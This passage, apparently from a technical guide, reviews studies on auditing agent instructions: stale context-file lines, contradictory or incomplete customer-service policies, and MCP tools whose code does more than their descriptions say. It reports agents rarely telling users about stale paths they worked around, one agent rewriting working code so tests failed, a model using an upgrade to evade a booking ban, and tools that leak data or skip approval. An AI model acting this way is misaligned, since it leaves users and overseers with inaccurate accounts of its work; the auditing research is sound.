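A checker should therefore treat a rule that the code has broken from the start differently from a missing file. It could report that 107 existing imports conflict with the rule and prompt the author to say whether the rule describes the code or sets a goal. If it is a goal, the author can say so in the context file and list the current exceptions. The checker can then fail only commits that add new violations. Ghimire and Damian likewise advise developers to mark rules that are goals, and they want checkers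 to support known exceptions. Sharma's ContextCov can already test some structural rules by analysing the dependency graph, and it passes rules that need interpretation to a language model.

### What stale lines do to an agent

Two experiments from late 2026 measured how stale instructions affect a coding agent. In one, the instructions contained paths and commands that no longer worked. In the other, they contained coding conventions that the project had abandoned.

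Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, took three stale lines from active open-source projects. One was the test command `pytest tests/ifds`, whose folder had moved. Another gave a file's old location, and the third explained how to add a component to a folder that had also moved. The researchers prepared 22 debugging tasks, several for each line, and ran every task with the line left stale, with it corrected and with it removed. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did the tasks in Claude Code, in 732 runs altogether. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent used the old path.

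| Line | Left stale | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| File location | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |
| Procedure | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |

The agents relied on a line when the task called for it. Every task in the first group ended with running the tests, but no task in the second group needed the file whose location was wrong. The agents fixed the bug in 724 of the 732 runs, and the stale lines had no detectable effect on how often they succeeded.

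The harm occurred while the agents were working. Because the folder was gone, the test command found no tests and ended with an error. The agents usually piped its output through `tail`, which prints only the last lines, so the shell reported success. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale command, the first check after the fix ran no tests at all. Sonnet used 7.8 tool calls per run with the stale command and 5.8 with the corrected one. This was the only difference in effort the researchers could detect for any of the three lines. They call it exploratory, and it was not statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

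The agents nearly always recovered, typically within a few calls, but they rarely told the user about the problem. Of the 133 runs in which an agent used a stale path, 21 ended with a message that mentioned the path. The tasks didn't ask agents to correct the instruction file, and none did in any of the 732 runs, so the next session would start with the same wrong line.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code used another, such as `print` in the file and `logging` in the code. Each convention in a pair was in the instruction file in some projects and in the code in others, so a model's own preferences could not explain the results. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol each added a feature to every project, in 320 runs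 altogether. Half of the runs included an extra sentence in the user's personal instruction file.

Without the sentence, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the stale file and 4.2% followed the code. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 final replies but mostly followed the file anyway. Codex CLI mentioned it in only 2 of 80. In 20 runs, Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs. Xu and Wu attribute the agents' preference for the file to how the text reaches the model. The file arrives as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output, which models learn to rank lower so that malicious text in a file can't redirect them.

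The added sentence instructed the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and to list each inconsistency in its final reply. With it, 91.4% of choices followed the code, no agent rewrote existing code, and the tests passed in all 160 runs. Both agents also reported the conflicts they found in every run, which gives a team a list of lines to correct.

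In both experiments, agents acted on stale text even when better information was available. A missing folder eventually produces an error that the agent can work around, though this takes extra effort and sometimes leaves an empty test. Following an abandoned convention produces no error, but the code doesn't match the rest of the project. This difference may also explain why Sonnet 5.5 reported almost every conflict in Xu and Wu's projects but only 17 of the 71 stale paths it used in the other experiment. It had already got past the missing folder by the time it wrote its final message.

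A lookup would catch all three of the lines that Mehtiyev and colleagues used, and they found their cases with a script that searched for missing paths. A lookup would not catch the conflict between `print` and `logging`, because both exist. Vasilopoulos (2026), in *Codified Context*, describes a similar problem in a 108,000-line game project, where outdated documents led agents at least twice to write code that conflicted with recent changes. In one case, an agent calculated damage from character statistics that the project had replaced, and the error showed up only in testing. Vasilopoulos's partial remedy is a script that compares recent commits with a list of which document covers which files. At the start of a session, it warns the agent if the files have changed and the document hasn't. The script can't tell whether the document is wrong, but it can flag a document even when everything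 named in it still exists.

Xu and Wu's sentence works even if nobody has found the stale line, but they tested it only where the instruction file, not the code, was outdated. The sentence could do harm when a rule states a goal. In the project that was removing MUI, it would tell the agent to follow the 132 existing imports. A team that adopts the sentence should mark its goals and say that they take priority over the existing code.

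When a check finds a stale line, someone has to decide whether to correct or delete it. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents chose the better of two coding conventions. The agents always chose it when a written standard recommended it, 33% of the time when they had only existing code to learn from, and never when an outdated standard recommended the worse one. Deleting a wrong convention is therefore better than leaving it in place. Deleting the stale test command, however, did not reduce Sonnet's tool calls. It used 7.8 either way, because without the line it had to work out how to run the tests. Correcting the line gave the best result in both studies, so deletion makes sense mainly when nobody knows what the correct line should be.

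## Finding contradictions and gaps in the instructions

Two instructions about a tool can contradict each other even when a lookup confirms that the tool exists. In the refund agent's matrix, row 2a is "Never email customers" and row 2b is "Email a receipt after every refund". Both rows pass the lookup because `send_email` exists, but the agent has to break one of them each time it issues a refund. Other instructions agree with each other but leave out a case, or are too vague to determine what the agent should do in it.

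This section separates these faults into five kinds because reviewers find and repair each kind differently. The examples come from the refund agent and assume some of the contents of its returns document.

| Fault | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contradiction | Rows 2a and 2b | By pattern: a duty and a prohibition share a tool |
| Conflict only in some situations | Row 5 requires the item back before a refund, while the returns document lets customers keep broken items and get their money at once | By judgement: someone has to think of a broken item |
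| Unclear priority | The system prompt and the returns document each claim the final word on refunds | Partly by pattern: a search finds words such as "overrides", but only the owner can rank the two |
| Missing case | Row 5 doesn't cover a return that the courier loses | By judgement |
| Vagueness | Row 8, "Be gentle with upset customers" | Partly by pattern: a word list finds some vague terms, but not whether they matter |

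### Contradictions that a program can find

A program can search the matrix for direct contradictions by listing, for each tool, every pair of linked statements in which one is a duty and the other a prohibition. For the refund agent, it lists three pairs. Under `send_email`, it pairs 2a with 2b, the duty to send a receipt. Under `issue_refund`, it pairs 2b with each of the refund limits in rows 5 and 7. The two `issue_refund` pairs are false alarms, because an agent can refuse some refunds and still send receipts for the rest.

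The program can't determine from the text alone which half of row 2 to keep, so the reviewer asks whoever wrote it. If the shop's manager says the ban was meant to stop promotional messages, the reviewer replaces both statements with "Email the customer one receipt after each completed refund, and send customers no other email." If the manager says the accounts system now sends the receipts, the reviewer deletes 2b instead.

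In *Arbiter*, published in March 2026 and corrected in October, Tony Mason applied a similar method to a real prompt. Mason divided Claude Code's system prompt into 56 blocks and labelled each by hand with its topic, the tools it governs, and whether it commands, forbids, advises or informs. Five rules define what to look for:

- a command that clashes with a prohibition
- the same constraint stated in several places
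- unclear markers of priority
- a dependency that the prompt doesn't state
- a word-for-word repeat

Comparing every block with every block under every rule takes 56 × 56 × 5 = 15,680 comparisons, although this counts each pair twice and compares each block with itself. Filters then remove pairs that share no topic or whose labels can't clash, which leaves 100 to 200.

Mason lists 21 problems. Four are direct contradictions about TodoWrite, a tool that keeps the agent's to-do list. The general instructions require the agent to use it at all times, while the instructions for saving code changes include "NEVER use TodoWrite". Thirteen are constraints repeated in two or three places with small differences in wording. Two involve unclear priority, and two involve unstated dependencies. Only the first four are contradictions in the ordinary sense, and a generous reader might take even those as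 a general rule with an exception. The 13 repeats don't conflict yet, but they will if someone edits one copy but not the others.

Mason judged that a program could detect 20 of the 21 from structure alone. The exception is a gap involving the agent's planning mode. That mode restricts the file-editing tools, while a general rule forbids editing files from the command line. The figure of 20 doesn't come from testing a program, and it assumes that the blocks are already labelled correctly, which requires understanding the text. Mason's own tool uses a language model to find repeats that aren't word for word.

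Without such labels, a pattern search can show only that words occur in the same document. Patsakis and colleagues searched their 407 system prompts for pairs of opposing requests. Of these, 286 ask for both brevity and thoroughness, and 85 tell the model both to ask clarifying questions and not to ask them. They warn that these matches don't prove a contradiction. A prompt may reasonably call for short chat replies and thorough code reviews.

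Instructions can conflict without giving opposite orders. *SHACR* (2026), a study of smart-home automation, compared detectors on a test set of 88 conflicts between rules. In 38 of them, two rules gave opposite orders to the same device. The other 50 came from the meaning of the rules or their physical effects. The two older detectors in the comparison could not find any of these 50 because they look only for opposite orders. The researchers built the test set, so the proportions may differ in a real home.

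*Conflict-Free Policy Languages for Probabilistic ML Predicates* (2026) makes a similar distinction for rules that route requests by subject. Logic alone is enough to find a rule whose condition can never hold, but finding that a physics question triggers both the mathematics and science rules requires knowing how the classifier handles actual questions.

### Open-ended reading by several models

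Mason also asked language models to read the prompts and note whatever they found interesting, without giving them rules to apply. Each model received the earlier models' findings and was told not to repeat them. Ten models in turn produced 116 findings on Claude Code's prompt. Shorter series produced 15 on Codex CLI's prompt and 21 on Gemini CLI's. The total cost was about $0.27, excluding one model that Mason used through a subscription.

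This kind of reading can reveal faults that no rule describes. Gemini CLI, for example, lets users save lasting preferences, but when a conversation grows too long, the agent replaces it with a summary in a fixed format that has no field for those preferences. Gemini CLI's prompt also requires a one-sentence explanation before every tool call and limits output to fewer than three lines, so the agent can't follow both instructions in a task with several tool calls.

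The October correction withdrew three claims, all of them about the open-ended reading:

- **When the reading stopped.** Mason had written that each series ran until three models in a row declined to continue. Only the Claude Code series did, and the others stopped at the first model to decline. They may have missed a good deal, since in the Claude Code series one model added 20 findings right after another had added 5.
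- **Protection against invented findings.** Mason had cited human review and agreement between models. In fact nobody recorded a verdict on any finding, and models that have orders not to repeat each other can't confirm each other's findings.
- **The value of using different models.** Mason had claimed that different models discover different kinds of fault. This is now a hypothesis, because the order not to repeat would push even a single model, run ten times, toward new topics. Mason did not run that comparison, which would cost less than a dollar.

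The correction did not change the 21 problems from the rule-based method. Readers can check the TodoWrite contradictions and Gemini CLI's two requirements against the quoted lines. But nobody knows how many of the 152 open-ended findings are real. The accuracy of the rule-based method is also unknown, because the 21 problems are both its result and its answer key, and only one person labelled them. *Arbiter* presents a repair by Google as outside confirmation of the lost preferences, but Google was fixing an infinite loop in the same part of the program. The evidence supports using both methods to list possible problems for a person to review, but not relying on either to decide what is wrong.

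### Asking for a concrete case

A conflict between two rules is easy to miss when it arises only in some situations, because each rule makes sense alone. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) looks for such conflicts in the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. In one case, a developer wants a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" and will feed the output straight into another program. One rule requires the model to return such output without comment, and another requires it to point out false premises.

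The VeriSpec method starts by splitting the document into 405 rules, each with a condition and a required behaviour. It keeps the exceptions and examples that explain each rule. Checking every pair would take more than 80,000 comparisons, so VeriSpec sorts the rules into 32 groups by topic and level of authority. Rules at different levels go in separate groups because the document already ranks them. A language model, Claude Opus 5, then reads each group five times. To report a conflict, the model must describe a concrete situation in which two rules apply, explain why no response could satisfy both, and show that the exceptions and examples don't resolve the conflict.

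Xie and colleagues compared this with simpler methods that used the same model and the same number of attempts. Two reviewers checked every report.

| Method | Conflicts reported | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole document in one prompt | 16 | 0 |
| Whole document given to a coding agent | 9 | 0 |
| Groups of rules, no concrete case required | 221 | 3 |
| Groups of rules, concrete case required | 13 | 5 |

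The difference between three and five confirmed conflicts is too small to mean much, but the fall from 221 reports to 13 is large. Most of the false reports came from overlooking an exception or an example elsewhere in the document. Even with the stricter method, 8 of the 13 reports were wrong, and nobody knows how many conflicts all four methods missed. OpenAI has begun internal discussions of the five confirmed conflicts. A reviewer can apply the same standard without software by recording a conflict only after someone has described a case that triggers it, such as a customer with a broken kettle for the refund agent.

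Models do better when the conflicts are obvious. In *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted contradictions in writing tasks, such as demands for exactly five sentences and for at least ten, and asked models whether each task contained a conflict, yes or no. The best model scored 91.5% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Conflicts between different kinds of requirement were harder to detect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 92.7% when both requirements were of one kind, such as two limits on length, and 74.6% when they were of different kinds, such as a set phrase and a tone. Annotators had also rewritten any conflict that was open to dispute, which doesn't happen with real instructions.

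The results are weaker on real context files. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) used a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to look for conflicting instructions in the AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md files of 100 popular projects. The model flagged 28 files, and one of the researchers confirmed 16, a precision of 57%, which was the lowest for the four problems they used it to find. They checked only the flagged files, so more than 16 could have conflicts. The file for Inkline, a library of interface components, tells agents in one place to put new components in `packages/ui/components` and in another to put them in `packages/components`. If only one of those folders exists, the lookup from the previous section shows which line is stale.

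The choice of model also affects how many conflicts are found. In *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026), researchers wrote an opposing rule for each rule in a small collection and asked two models which existing rules it conflicted with. With identical prompts, one model identified 9 of 11 conflicts and the other identified 5. In a separate case, neither model found a conflict between two rules with no words in common in five attempts, but running the code on a recorded input exposed it at once because 29.75 turned into an error. For rules that affect money or deletion, it is useful to run a few recorded cases as well as read the rules.

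### Gaps in two customer-service policies

Contradictions are at least visible in the text, whereas a missing case leaves nothing to search for. The most detailed audit of such gaps concerns τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Each task gives an agent a written policy, some tools and a simulated customer, and compares the outcome with one expected answer. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, examined the airline and retail policies clause by clause, asking four questions:

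- **Scope:** Does the clause cover this case?
- **Boundary:** Does it settle edge cases, such as a change that costs nothing?
- **Composition:** Is it clear what happens when several clauses apply?
- **Assumption:** Does it depend on something left unsaid?

Cao sorted the gaps into five kinds and found 17 from the text alone, 15 in the airline policy and 2 in the retail policy.

| Kind of gap | Number | Example |
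|---|---|---|
| Case not covered | 4 | Cancelling and rebooking to get around a ban on changes |
| Edge case left out | 6 | A customer wants compensation for a delay but doesn't want to change the booking |
| Undefined condition | 4 | "Within the last 24 hrs", without a clear starting point |
| Unclear combination of rules | 3 | Upgrading a ticket and then changing the flight |
| Conflicting clauses | 0 | None |

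The zero in the last row means that a search for contradictions would have found none of the 17. Cao recorded one pair of conflicting clauses, about travel insurance, but left it out of the count because the benchmark's expected answer was wrong under any reading of them. AI tools suggested candidates and Cao classified them, so another auditor might get a different number.

Three models, GPT-5, Kimi K2 Thinking and Mistral Large 3, attempted each task four times. Five of the gaps affected 7 of the 50 airline tasks, and no gap affected any of the 114 retail tasks. The models succeeded in 37% of runs on the seven affected tasks and in 51% on the other airline tasks. Their results also varied more between attempts on the affected tasks.

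These differences probably overstate the effect of the gaps. Cao looked for affected tasks mainly among those that at least one run had failed, which by itself lowers their success rate. Several of Kimi's failures were also unrelated to policy. On one task, all four of its runs broke down before reaching the question of compensation.

### Working through the upgrade case

Two lines of the airline policy seem clear when read separately: "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" and "All reservations, including basic economy, can change cabin without changing the flights."

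Suppose a customer with a basic economy ticket wants a different flight. The agent first upgrades the ticket to economy without changing the flights, which the second line permits. The policy lets economy customers change flights, so the agent then makes the change. A rule allows each step, but the customer ends up with something that the first line seems to forbid. The flight change is allowed if "basic economy" refers to the reservation as it now stands, but not if it refers to the ticket as the customer bought it, and the policy doesn't specify which.

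The benchmark is inconsistent about whether upgrading a ticket lifts the ban on changes. In Task 32, a customer wants a nonstop flight and is willing to upgrade if necessary, and the agent is expected to upgrade the ticket and then change the flight. In Task 45, a customer with a family emergency wants a refund or a later flight, and the agent is expected to refuse everything. Kimi treated the ban as still applying after an upgrade in Task 32, but in one run of Task 45 it offered the customer an upgrade as a way around the ban. Only 1 of the 12 runs of Task 32 succeeded, although some of the failures had other causes. For instance, three runs upgraded the ticket and changed the flight in a single call where the benchmark expected two.

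A later version, τ³-bench, revised all seven affected tasks but left both policies unchanged. In Task 32 the customer now asks for the upgrade first, and in Task 45 the customer now refuses any upgrade. Both tasks now have a clear answer, but the same question will arise with any customer who doesn't mention upgrades.

Cao proposes adding a sentence forbidding agents from suggesting an upgrade for this purpose unless the customer asks for one. That fits both revised tasks, but it would have produced the opposite of the expected answer in the original Task 32, where the customer was willing to upgrade but didn't ask to. It also leaves unclear whether the ban still applies after an upgrade. A reviewer would do better to ask the airline and write down the answer.

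The refund agent has a similar gap. Row 7 limits refunds to $200 per customer per day, so the agent could split a $350 refund into $200 today and $150 tomorrow without breaking the limit. The shop may be happy with this, or it may have meant larger refunds to go to a manager.

### Why the retail gaps did no harm

One of the two retail gaps is in a rule that the agent may call the tools for exchanging or modifying an order only once per order. The rule doesn't specify whether a failed attempt counts. In practice this makes no difference, because modifying an order changes its status, and the tools then reject further changes.

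Cao suggests that gaps generally cause trouble when a policy is too complex for the tools to enforce. The airline policy has 24 conditional clauses and its tools make 18 validation checks, while the retail policy has 13 clauses and its tools make 32 checks. The airline policy also includes two warnings that the tools don't check whether a customer qualifies, so the agent has to apply the rules itself.

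The explanation is plausible, but comparing two policies isn't enough to confirm it. The airline policy is more complex and its tools are more permissive, so either difference, or some other feature of the tasks, could explain the result. Cao acknowledges this. A better test would keep the airline policy, make the tools stricter, and check whether the agents' behaviour became consistent.

The finding that no retail tasks were affected also depends on what counts as a gap. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two policies and identifies gaps in seven airline tasks and three retail tasks. In one retail task, a customer receives a broken chair and wants an identical one. The written policy allows exchanges only for a different version of the product, but the expected answer is to make the exchange. Cao had considered exchanges for identical items and decided they did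 not reveal a true ambiguity.

Choi and colleagues looked for places where the text differs from what the business wants, even if the text is clear. This broader definition is more useful to a company checking its own policy, but the company can't apply it just by comparing documents. It also needs someone who knows what the company would do in a given case.

Choi and colleagues also measured how much clarifying the policy helps. They wrote new tasks around each gap and gave them to Gemini 3 Pro, which succeeded in 1% of runs on the airline tasks. After a person added a sentence to the policy for each gap, it succeeded in 90%. An agent that follows the written rule fails these tasks, so the 1% success rate doesn't mean that the model was incompetent.

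### Why style warnings are poor evidence

Several programs check prompts for style, much as a grammar checker does. Patsakis and colleagues ran one of them, PromptLint, on their 407 system prompts. It flagged overly long sentences in 386 of them (95%), vague quantities in 87%, inconsistent terms in 81%, and weak or passive phrasing in 78%.

A warning that appears on nearly every prompt can't separate good prompts from bad ones. The number of long-sentence warnings also rose with document length, with a correlation of 0.99. Lists and code are part of the problem, because programs split them into sentences differently. Even PromptLint's more serious warnings can mislead. It reported possible passwords or keys in four prompts, but a manual check found only instructions for handling them.

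There is also little evidence that poor style leads to errors. Software engineers use the term "requirement smells" for features of a specification that may indicate a defect, such as vague wording. *On the Impact of Requirements Smells in Prompts* (2025) tests whether these smells hurt a language model's ability to link requirements to code, but still describes the effect of linguistic quality on models as unclear. *On the Impact of Requirement Smells in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) calls those results mixed, depending on the task and the kind of smell.

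The six smells that dos Santos and colleagues looked for in AGENTS.md files also include problems of length and placement, and 91 of the 100 files had at least one smell. The most common, with 58 confirmed cases, was repeating rules that a linter already enforces, which takes up space but doesn't mislead the agent. Excessive length, meaning at least 200 lines, was also common and affected 42 files, including some of those 58. Length may help a reviewer decide where to look first, since 13 of the 16 files with confirmed conflicts were that long. This is to be expected, because a longer file has more pairs of statements that could conflict.

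Style checkers can also miss serious errors. "Never email customers" contradicts "Email a receipt after every refund", but both instructions are short, active and specific, and neither would trigger any of PromptLint's four common warnings. A team that runs such a checker should treat its output as editing advice and not count it among the findings.

### Leaving conflicts to the model

The main objection to all this work is that a capable model resolves most conflicts sensibly. The objection has some merit. Claude Code was useful to many people while its prompt contained the TodoWrite contradictions, and *Arbiter* accepts that the system works most of the time. People also work under imperfect rules, and a company that tried to remove every ambiguity would end up with a policy too long to follow.

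Models often resolve conflicts between instructions without telling anyone, and not always in the same way. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models two opposing roles with equal authority, such as risk-seeking and risk-averse. When asked directly whether the roles were compatible, the models raised the conflict in 96% of replies. When given an ordinary task, they did not mention it in half of their replies, and in 45% they simply followed one role. Changing how the prompt combined the two roles affected how models handled the conflict almost nine times as much as ordinary rewording did. An editor who merges two sentences could therefore change an agent's behaviour without meaning to.

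Larger models do the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the best at detecting the contradictions that He and colleagues planted, but when it carried out the tasks, it alerted the user in only 45% of cases. In Cao's airline tasks, GPT-5 used the upgrade to get around the ban in one run of Task 45 and declined to in another, with the same policy and customer.

Newer models have replaced all of these, so the exact percentages may no longer apply. But in Xu and Wu's experiment with newer agents, Claude Code usually reported conflicts unprompted and Codex CLI rarely did. So a team can't assume that its agent will report a conflict, and a report at the end of a run comes too late if the agent has already refunded the money.

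How much a conflict matters depends on the instruction. Few people will mind if an agent keeps a to-do list only some of the time, but a shop has a problem if its agent refunds one customer and refuses another in the same position, even if both decisions were defensible. Reviewers can reasonably let the model resolve small conflicts and spend their time on the rules where a mistake would have serious consequences.

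Lee and colleagues found that models that didn't report a conflict during a task nearly always identified it when asked. This suggests that the agent that resolves a conflict can also detect it, contrary to what Mason argues. The request has to be separate from the task, and it is best made before the agent starts work.

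## Comparing tool descriptions with tool code

Row 3 of the refund agent's matrix, "`get_order` is read-only", is false because `get_order` marks each order as reviewed. The row still passes all the checks described so far, since the tool exists, the statement is clear and no other instruction contradicts it. The agent is unlikely to notice the error because the model normally receives only a tool's description, not its code.

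Small details in that text can affect which tool a model picks. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) offered five models pairs of email tools that differed only in the name of one argument. When they renamed `to` as `recipient_id` in one of the tools, the models chose that tool in 1% to 10% of trials, probably because `recipient_id` suggests an identifier rather than an email address. When the new name was `receiver`, they chose it in 35% to 51%. Since the schema also describes the tool, a check should compare both the schema and the description with the code. Li and colleagues turned the models' reasoning off or to its lowest setting, so models that reason before choosing may respond differently.

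### Defining a mismatch

The most precise account of the problem comes from Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*. They treat a tool as a pair, T = (D, C), where D is everything the model sees (the name, schema and description) and C is the code. Φ stands for the tool's functions and Ψ for its effects on the environment, such as changed files. The tool has a description-code inconsistency if

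`(Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) or (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim)`

Here "claim" marks what D conveys and "act" marks what C does. A tool is inconsistent if its claimed and actual functions differ, or if it has an effect that its description doesn't disclose. The condition on functions is stricter because a tool fails it by doing either more or less than its description promises. A tool fails the condition on effects only by doing more, so one that warns of a file change but never makes it is still consistent.

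Shi and colleagues divide mismatches into seven subtypes and illustrate each with the same file-search tool. The first four in the table concern functions and the last three concern effects.

| Subtype | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | "Search local files by name" | Also searches cloud storage |
| Overclaimed function | "Search local and cloud files by name" | Searches only local files |
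| Misclaimed function | "Search local files by name" | Deletes the named file |
| Ambiguous function | "Process local files" | Searches by name |
| Resource overconsumption | "Search local files by name" | Indexes the whole disk first |
| State mutation | "Search local files by name" | Also gives every user full access to the search folder |
| Data leakage | "Search local files by name" | Also uploads the search term to a remote server |

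A vague description such as "Process local files" fits the definition awkwardly because it is not false. Read literally, the definition also covers trivial effects, such as writing a line to a log. *SkillConsist* (2026), which describes a related method for skills, singles out effects that using the skill can trigger and that either return to the agent or change the environment outside the package. A reviewer could apply the same test to decide which undisclosed effects to report.

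The review mark in row 3 is stored in the shop's database, outside the tool, so by that test it is a state mutation. The reviewer can correct either the description or the code, depending on what the mark is for. Suppose the shop's staff use it to track which orders a person has looked at. Changing the description to "Looks up an order and marks it as reviewed" would make the tool consistent under the definition, but the agent would keep marking orders that no person has looked at. The shop therefore removes the write from `get_order`, which makes row 3 true.

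MCP servers can also make such claims through machine-readable labels. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) surveyed the labels on 98,291 tools. The label for destructive actions appeared on 65.8% of them, but it applies only to tools not marked as read-only, which left 12.9% with a label that applied. The survey didn't involve calling the tools, so it doesn't show whether the labels are true. If `get_order` had been labeled read-only, the reviewer would have had a second false claim to resolve.

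### How DCIChecker works

Shi and colleagues built a program called DCIChecker that compares descriptions with code in MCP servers written in Python. It doesn't run the tools. The check has five steps:

1. Find the tools. DCIChecker searches the source code for four common ways of registering a tool. It takes the description from the registration or, if there is none, from the docstring, the explanatory text at the top of a Python function.
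2. Gather the code. It starts with the entry function, which runs when the model calls the tool, and follows calls to other functions in the same project to a depth of three. It skips common libraries such as those for mathematics and logging.
3. List the sensitive calls, such as network requests, reads of secret keys and commands that start other programs. Where possible, it includes their arguments, such as the address that a request goes to.
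4. Ask a language model two separate questions about the same material: whether the description and code are consistent, and whether they are inconsistent. Each answer includes a subtype, if there is a mismatch, and the reasons.
5. Arbitrate. If the two answers agree, including on the subtype, DCIChecker accepts them. Otherwise, the model gets both sets of reasons and makes a final decision.

The helper functions matter because the entry function may be nearly empty. The entry function of `get_order` might only call `load_order`, which reads the order and sets the mark, so a reviewer who read only the entry function would miss the write. DCIChecker would include `load_order`, but its seven categories of sensitive call don't cover databases, so the model would have to identify the write from the code.

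Following calls three layers deep seems to be enough for most tools. Of the 9,975 tools whose call chains Shi and colleagues counted, 84.5% needed no more than two layers. At the third layer, only 4.7% of the calls led to more of the project's own code, and the rest went to libraries or built-in functions.

### What the checker found

DCIChecker extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers. No description was found for 2,170 of the tools, possibly because some developers don't realise that the docstring becomes the description. DCIChecker compared the remaining 17,030 and flagged 1,907, which is 11.2% of those compared and 9.9% of all the tools. Flagged tools appeared in 775 servers, or 35%.

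Overclaiming was the most common subtype, with 35.4% of the flagged tools. Undisclosed side effects of all three kinds made up 24.8%. According to its description, one trading tool needs the user's approval before it submits each order, but the code submits the order without asking. This is worse than a missing feature because an agent's designer may leave out their own approval step, believing that the tool has one. Another tool is described as converting a "local PDF file" to text, but it uploads the file to an outside service. A third should only echo a message, but it adds a secret key to the reply.

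The mismatches were concentrated in 183 servers, about 8% of the total, which accounted for 60% of the flagged tools. In servers with several flagged tools, about two-thirds of those tools had the server's most common subtype. Shi and colleagues suggest that tools on one server often share templates and documentation habits. A reviewer who finds one overclaiming description should therefore read the others from the same server closely.

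### How the question changes the answer

To measure accuracy, Shi and colleagues randomly sampled 200 tools that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 that it had passed. Two of the researchers labelled each tool by hand, and a third settled their disagreements. They found 197 real mismatches. The table compares the complete method with each question on its own.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
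| Asking only whether the pair is consistent | 95.9% | 47.2% |
| Asking only whether the pair is inconsistent | 78.8% | 100% |
| Asking both and arbitrating | 96.0% | 97.5% |

The model missed more than half of the 197 real mismatches when asked whether a description and its code agreed. It found all of them when asked whether the two disagreed, but it also raised 53 false alarms. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with whatever a question suggests.

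The direction of the question may not be the whole explanation, because the two prompts also set different standards. The consistency prompt tells the model to focus on whether the functions align and ignore style. The inconsistency prompt tells it to look for "any evidence" that the code departs from the description or goes beyond it. A fairer test of sycophancy would keep the standard the same and reverse only the question. Either way, a model asked to confirm that everything matches will probably miss many mismatches.

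This weakness hardly showed on artificial examples. Shi and colleagues also made 280 inconsistent pairs by altering consistent ones, 40 for each subtype, and asking the consistency question alone caught 91.8% of them. Real mismatches seem to be subtler than planted ones, so a team that tests its checker only on planted errors may overestimate it. The complete method caught at least 38 of the 40 planted pairs for every subtype except ambiguity, where it caught 26, so vague descriptions may need a human reader.

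Arbitration removes most of the false alarms, but it also removes a few correct flags. The complete method missed five mismatches in the sample of real tools. The inconsistency question had flagged all five, so the model must have dismissed them during arbitration. That question flagged 250 tools and the complete method flagged 200, so arbitration dismissed at least 50 flags, of which roughly one in ten were correct. For tools that move money or delete data, it could be worth having a person read the dismissed flags too.

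### Recalculating the recall

DCIChecker's recall of 97.5% was measured on a labelled sample in which half the tools were ones it had flagged. In the full set, it flagged only 11.2% of tools. The sample therefore greatly underrepresents the tools it passed, which include all its misses.

Weighting the two halves by their true sizes gives a lower figure. Shi and colleagues don't make this calculation, but their numbers allow it:

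1. DCIChecker passed 17,030 − 1,907 = 15,123 tools.
2. In the sample, 5 of the 200 passed tools had a mismatch, or 2.5%. Applied to 15,123 tools, that rate gives about 378 missed mismatches.
3. In the sample, 192 of the 200 flagged tools had a real mismatch, or 96%. Applied to 1,907 tools, that gives about 1,831 real mismatches found.
4. Recall is the number found divided by the number that exist: 1,831 ÷ (1,831 + 378), or about 83%.

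On this estimate, DCIChecker misses about one mismatch in six, rather than one in forty, and the share of described tools with a mismatch rises from 11.2% to about 13%. The estimate is extrapolated from only five misses, so it is imprecise. A 95% interval for the miss rate runs from about 1.1% to 5.7%, which would put the recall between about 68% and 92%. The precision of 96% needs no correction, because it depends only on the flagged tools.

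The sample also favors DCIChecker in the comparison with other checkers. DCIChecker found 192 of the 197 real mismatches, while Shi and colleagues' reconstruction of MCPDiff, an earlier method for comparing MCP descriptions with code, found 90. But nearly all of the 197 were in the sample because DCIChecker had flagged them, so a mismatch that only MCPDiff could find had little chance of being included. The 280 planted pairs weren't selected this way, and DCIChecker caught 263 of them to MCPDiff's 112, though the pairs follow DCIChecker's own list of subtypes.

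### Other large studies of MCP servers

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, compared descriptions with code in a collection of 10,831 servers. They counted 931 cases of behaviour missing from the description and 572 of described behaviour missing from the code. Shi and colleagues found the opposite, with more overclaims than omissions. Wang and colleagues' counts are rough, because they used a small model, GPT-4o mini, and asked it to identify problems, the kind of question that produced the most false alarms for Shi and colleagues.

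Their largest category of inaccuracy, with 3,449 cases, was a wrong explanation of what an argument means. None of the seven subtypes is specifically about arguments, so a reviewer may want to add argument meanings to the check. If the description of `issue_refund` gives `amount` in dollars and the code expects cents, a customer who is owed $50 will get 50 cents. Validating the call against the schema can't catch the error, because dollars and cents are both numbers.

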